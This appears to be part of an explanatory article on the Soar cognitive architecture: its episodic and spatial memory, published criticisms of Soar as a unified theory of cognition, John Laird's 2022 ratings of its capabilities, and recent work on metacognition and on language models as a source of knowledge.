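A cue for episodic memory describes part of a situation, such as a windy day with a left-handed batter. Soar retrieves the episode that matches best, with a bias towards recent ones, and the agent can then move to earlier or later episodes. Joe could retrieve the moment when he threw the fast ball and move forward to see the home run.

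An agent can use these memories to recall where it last saw an object, predict what an action will do, or work out why something went wrong. In the 2006 report, Laird wanted memories to come back unprompted when the present strikingly resembles the past, as well as when the agent asks for them. At the time, Soar supported only deliberate retrieval, and in his 2022 description, rules still create every retrieval cue.

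To limit the amount of data in episodic memory, Soar stores only the changes between one episode and the next, and a developer can exclude details that change constantly, such as raw sensor readings. The store still grows, and retrieving old episodes gradually takes longer. Episodic memory also does not generalise, so an agent with a thousand snapshots of games still has to work out any rule about pitching.

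Replacing a10 with a real memory would also affect what Joe learns. Soar could trace c1 back through a10 because a10 was a rule with visible conditions. It cannot trace why episodic memory returned a particular snapshot, and a chunk's conditions do not include recalled knowledge. Unless other rules had tested the wind and the batter's handedness, the new chunk would be the same as a6, preferring the curve whenever Joe was considering both pitches.

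The developers recommend writing rules that compare the memory with the present situation, so that the relevant details enter the chunk. One benefit they point out is that an agent can store instructions, recall them in a substate and learn a rule from them that works without the instructions.

### Images and space

Semantic and episodic memory hold symbols, such as "block 5 is red". Symbols leave out the detail an agent needs to work out whether a moving arm will hit something. The spatial-visual system (SVS), which sits between perception and working memory, holds this detail as two-dimensional images or three-dimensional scenes.

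An agent uses commands called filters to extract symbolic information from a scene, for example that one object is to the left of another or is 34 inches high. It can also add imaginary objects to the scene, move or rotate them, and check for collisions. One Soar agent tests a route by simulating a vehicle driving along it. Another controls a robot arm that sometimes hides a block from the camera. The agent can tell from its knowledge of the scene that the block is still there.

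SVS is limited to vision, and the long-term memory for images is still experimental. Keeping images separate from symbols lets Soar process each efficiently, but the agent has to use commands to move information between the two.

### From WOW to MOM

Laird shows how the parts work together with three spoken instructions, which an agent built by James Boggs can follow.

The first is to imagine the word "WOW". Rules parse the sentence, look up the meanings of its words in semantic memory and put a command for SVS in working memory. SVS then retrieves an image of the word from the long-term memory for images.

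The next instruction is to turn the word upside down. Rules interpret the sentence in the same way and send the command to SVS, which rotates the image, identifies the result as "MOM", and adds that word to working memory. Rules then retrieve the word's meaning from semantic memory.

Finally, the agent has to say when it last saw its mother's sister. Rules query semantic memory to identify this aunt, then query episodic memory for the most recent time the agent saw her, and use the result to produce a reply.

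At each step, rules start the retrieval or the command, and the result comes back through working memory, so the memories do not need to connect directly.

### What Soar gained and lost

The first design principle in the Soar manual is still that Soar should have as few distinct mechanisms as possible. Soar once had one form of permanent knowledge, one form of temporary knowledge, one way of creating goals and one way of learning. Its developers explain that they added the new memories and learning mechanisms only after applying Soar to varied tasks in complex environments and finding the original ones insufficient.

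The manual doesn't list the failures, but a10 suggests the problem was that chunking could only summarise what an agent had worked out in a substate. An agent that needed a record of everything that happened to it, or a running average of how well an action had worked, would have had to build it through deliberate reasoning.

The additions weakened Soar as a theory of the mind in one respect. Chunking had been Soar's only way to change long-term memory, and Lehman and colleagues had inferred from this that it underlies all human learning. Soar now has other ways, so that inference no longer holds. A theory with one learning mechanism is also easier to refute, because any kind of learning it cannot produce counts against it. But simplicity is no advantage if people have several kinds of memory, and Laird based the framework for episodic memory on the psychologist Endel Tulving's studies of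 it in humans.

With several mechanisms, people who build agents have to decide whether a piece of knowledge belongs in a rule, in semantic memory or in both. The mechanisms can also interfere with one another, as chunking does with random choices and recalled memories. But they also let an agent remember its past without a developer writing each memory by hand.

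## What the authors claim for Soar, and how Laird rates it

### The evidence in 1996

Joe Rookie illustrates how Soar works, but he is no evidence that people think that way. Lehman and colleagues found it hard to imagine what in his baseball knowledge might be general to human cognition. To support Soar as a candidate for Newell's unified theory, they pointed to three models from the Soar community, which then had more than 100 researchers:

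- NL-Soar understands and produces sentences. It accounts for many findings about language, including people's trouble with garden-path sentences.
- SCA learns categories as rules, for example that something small and round that rolls is probably a ball. Its response times, accuracy and speed of learning vary with the type of category much as people's do.
- NOVA models visual attention. It uses one set of mechanisms to explain how quickly people react to what they see, with different kinds of advance cue, and how they lose their memory of it.

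Each model covers findings that no single theory had explained before. Because all three run in Soar, they share its assumptions about memory and problem solving, so they are at least compatible. Lehman and colleagues consider this only a weak form of unification, since the stronger form requires the models to work together in one program.

Several projects had started on this. NTD-Soar combined NL-Soar and NOVA with knowledge about launching the space shuttle, to model how the NASA Test Director works and talks with the rest of the launch team. Instructo-Soar extended NL-Soar with the ability to learn procedures from instructions. IMPROV used SCA to correct an agent's beliefs about what its actions do. Even so, the authors wrote that they were a long way from a full unified theory.

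### Does Soar rule enough out?

Lehman and colleagues point out that a developer could organise Joe's knowledge in many ways, and that moving operators between problem spaces would change what he learns. They see some of this freedom as useful, since people differ, but ask how Soar has helped the search for a unified theory if it still allows too many arrangements.

"A Gentle Introduction to Soar" replies that theories of particular abilities add further limits, because they constrain one another when combined in one program. NTD-Soar could not put off listening indefinitely, because in NL-Soar the sounds of speech soon fade, and it had to work out meaning word by word. The need to handle language during other tasks also permanently changed NL-Soar's structure. This is a good argument for combining models. But the limits on listening came from NL-Soar, which is content rather than part of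 the architecture, so they are weaker evidence that Soar's own mechanisms rule much out.

Commentators on Newell's 1990 book had already made a similar complaint. Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird (1993), in *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, included the "undetermined character" of psychological theory in Soar in a list of challenges to meet. (They cited no work in response to another item, Soar's bias towards AI.)

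Huffman, Miller and Laird (1993) gave a detailed answer the same year in *Learning from Instruction*. They accepted that the architecture matters most in very quick tasks, which leave time for only a few of its basic steps, and that behaviour over minutes or hours depends mainly on what a person knows. For these longer tasks, they derived 14 consequences from six basic properties of Soar and preferred models that fit those consequences.

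They applied this method to Instructo-Soar. Soar can detect that it lacks knowledge, so the model requests instruction when it cannot proceed. The model cannot inspect its own rules, so it cannot look up an instruction it received earlier and has to reconstruct it with some effort. It first learns a new procedure by rote. Later, it simulates carrying out each instruction, works out why the instruction leads to the goal, and learns a general rule.

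The method helps a developer, but only in finding the model that is most natural in Soar, and a less natural one would still run. Huffman and colleagues also noted that few studies had looked at how people learn from this kind of instruction, so they had little human data to check the model against.

Cooper and Shallice (1995) were much harsher in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that its methodological foundations were insecure, that it was poorly specified as a psychological theory, and that it did not stand up to close empirical testing.

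One of their criticisms led to a direct test. Newell had modelled quick reactions as a series of small operators, selected one at a time. Cooper and Shallice argued that this would slow the main task by up to 120 milliseconds when someone was doing two tasks at once, a delay that did not match the data. In *Cognitive Architecture and Modeling Idiom*, Lallement and John (1998) built such a model for an experiment in which 24 people used a joystick to keep a moving cursor inside a target. Whenever an arrow appeared, which happened occasionally, they also had to press a key to show which way it pointed.

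On both tasks, the Soar model's results were on average within 10% of the human results. Two models that could do more in parallel, one in the EPIC architecture and the other in an experimental version of Soar, did about as well. The one-at-a-time model matched them because Soar selects an operator separately from applying it. The model could select a joystick movement, detect that its eyes had left the cursor, and cancel the movement before making it. An earlier version of the model that did not use this feature had twice the tracking error.

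This answers the criticism about speed, but Lallement and John conceded that three models with different accounts of thinking had all fitted the data. In the key-pressing task, thinking determined only 20 to 30% of the response time. Most of the rest came from the modules for seeing and moving, which all three models took from EPIC. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for Soar's account of thinking. Small programming details also had large effects, and published descriptions often left them out.

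Lallement and John doubted that any single task could identify the right architecture. Like Newell, they hoped that a large and varied set of tasks would narrow down the candidates.

Cooper (2007) later defended the general approach in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*. He argued that an architecture can develop scientifically even if no result could refute it directly, as long as its developers follow the broad principles of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who judged research programmes by how they develop over time. Newell had also appealed to Lakatos, but Cooper thought Newell's own architecture followed those principles only loosely.

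### From a theory of people to a basis for agents

In his 2022 introduction, Laird judges Soar mainly by what its agents can do. One of the largest agents is TacAir-Soar, which has more than 8,000 rules. In military training simulations in the 1990s, it flew every type of US tactical mission for planes, changing its plans in flight and communicating in standard military language.

Matching human timing has become less important. In Newell's scheme, one decision corresponds to about a tenth of a second of human thought. Soar can run hundreds to thousands of times faster than that, and Laird uses Newell's figures only to relate Soar's steps to human performance.

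The objection about constraint is also weaker given the new aim, because the freedom to organise knowledge in many ways is an advantage to someone building a robot. But a robot's success is not evidence that human thought works the same way.

Some researchers still use Soar to study people. Jule Schatz led work on a model of the Remote Associates Test, in which a person sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". The model searches a large store of word associations in semantic memory, using spreading activation. The best version predicts how hard people find each problem with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Laird calls this surprisingly good. The result depends on the associations stored in the model as well as on how Soar retrieves them.

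### Laird's ratings

Laird rates Soar on capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gives a "yes" if Soar agents achieve the capability to a significant extent, a "partial" if some agents have shown aspects of it but it is not commonly available, and a "no" if no Soar agent has demonstrated it. Nine of the capabilities come from a list in Newell's 1990 book, and Laird includes Newell's own ratings for comparison.

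| Capability | Newell, 1990 | Laird, 2022 | Laird's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Yes | Yes | Agents respond to the current situation in real time |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Yes | Yes | Agents can pursue several complex tasks at once |
| Real-time operation | Yes | Yes | Decisions are fast enough even with large memories |
| Rich, detailed environments | Yes | Yes | Developers have used Soar in over 20 real robots and many simulations |
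| Symbols and abstraction | Yes | Yes | Agents reason deliberately with symbols |
| Language | No | Partial | Some agents use restricted language, but none handles unrestricted language |
| Learning from experience | Yes | Partial | Soar has several ways to learn, but developers must design agents to use them |
| Autonomy within a social community | No | Partial | Agents are autonomous but have had little social life |
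| Self-awareness | No | No | Agents have no explicit representation of themselves |
| Reasoning with images and space | – | Yes | SVS supports two- and three-dimensional scenes |
| Diverse types of knowledge | – | Yes | Soar stores skills, facts, experiences and images |
| Commonsense knowledge | – | No | Agents do not start with a large body of it |
| Reasoning about past and future | – | Yes | Agents can plan and recall past episodes |
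| Reasoning about one's own thinking | – | Partial | Substates help with decisions about actions, but other kinds need extra knowledge |
| Emotion | – | Partial | Researchers have tried using emotional appraisals as rewards |

That makes eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no", for a total of 15. Laird gives the total as 16, but his numbering skips number 8, one of the items on Newell's list that he left out because they apply mainly to biological systems.

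Laird raises language and social autonomy from "no" to "partial" because of agents built since 1990, some of which work in teams. Newell's scale also had no middle value, so he could not have rated them "partial". Laird lowers learning from "yes" to "partial", although Soar has more ways to learn now than when Newell rated it. He says he is a bit stricter about learning, and notes that Soar still does not learn facts automatically, form general perceptual categories, or learn to predict the effects of its own actions.

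Laird says that real-time behaviour requires a decision cycle of about 50 milliseconds, and that Soar achieves this with millions of items in long-term memory. Agents have used even tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes without becoming too slow to react. As evidence of autonomy, he mentions that some agents have run for 30 days without interruption.

Four of the ratings draw on one agent, Rosie, which learns new tasks by talking with an instructor. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each one, it learns the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure and what any special terms, such as "captured", mean in that game. It generalises from a single lesson. Rosie has also learned to make deliveries on a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol rooms and raise the alarm if it finds a fire.

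Rosie is good evidence that Soar's parts can work together on varied tasks, but weaker evidence about Soar agents in general, because it relies on rules and facts that other agents do not have. Laird gives this as one reason for rating learning only "partial".

### What Laird thinks is missing

Laird writes that an optimist would see these ratings as "well past the halfway point". But after 40 years of working with Soar, he still feels that something essential is missing, and he has two theories about it.

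One criticism is that the ratings are too generous. Most of them record whether a capability exists, and researchers tend to treat success on several tasks as proof that the capability will work on every task. An agent that can plan a route and its moves in a few board games, for example, might fail to plan a meal. Laird accepts that a harsher judge would lower many of the ratings to "partial".

The other theory is about Soar agents' complete inability to "bootstrap" themselves, by which Laird means starting from the architecture and some innate knowledge and becoming capable across a broad range of tasks. Even Rosie gets very little further without close human guidance. It cannot learn new abstract concepts or operators on its own.

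Stricter grading would reveal the first problem. Solving the second would require a better agent, and Laird does not know whether building one would mean changing Soar. For common sense, he leaves open whether agents just lack innate knowledge or whether Soar's memories and learning mechanisms are inadequate.

Two projects under way in 2022 addressed parts of the problem. Steven Jones was developing rules that let an agent learn what its actions do from its episodic memories, then plan with that knowledge. Laird reports progress towards learning new operators this way. James Boggs had just started work on a single agent that would learn many Atari games. The group expected it to learn far faster than deep reinforcement learning alone, because it would start with general knowledge of two-dimensional games and simple instructions.

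### Reasoning about one's own thinking

Laird has since returned to metacognition, which he rated "partial". Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, start from an abstract description of what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. They propose three additions:

- Each module would report its current state in working memory, for example that a search of memory has failed or that a word seems familiar.
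- Episodic memory would let an agent go back over its earlier reasoning.
- Working memory would hold imagined past or future situations, marked so that the agent does not mistake them for the present.

The proposal would require only modest changes to Soar, which already has episodic memory and substates. Soar lacks a built-in signal for how desirable a situation is, which Sigma has in some form.

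In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". The word is uncommon but feels very familiar, so the agent concludes that it was probably a previous answer and discards it.

In another example, a robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator closes the door after each item and reopens it for the next. Its instructor tells it to improve. The robot recalls what it did, notices the wasted steps, imagines leaving the door open and learns a rule for next time. It finds the fault and the remedy itself, but only starts looking because the instructor prompted it. It also needs to have rules for analysing its own behaviour already. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not specify in detail the large body of knowledge that human-like metacognition would need.

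Soar's publications page lists a 2026 sequel by the same four people, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*.

### Language models as a source of knowledge

Laird was already working with large language models in 2022, though his introduction from that year does not discuss them. The Soar publications page lists a 2022 paper by James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird about prompting language models to help agents learn tasks. The same four published *Improving knowledge extraction from LLMs for task learning through agent analysis* in 2024.

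This work could help with both the missing common sense and the need for close guidance. A language model could supply everyday knowledge that nobody has written into Soar and answer some of the questions that Rosie would otherwise ask a person. But the agent would still depend on an outside source, so this would not be enough for it to form new abstract concepts on its own.

Wray, Kirk and Laird's 2025 paper, *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, is about using patterns from cognitive architectures in agents based on language models.
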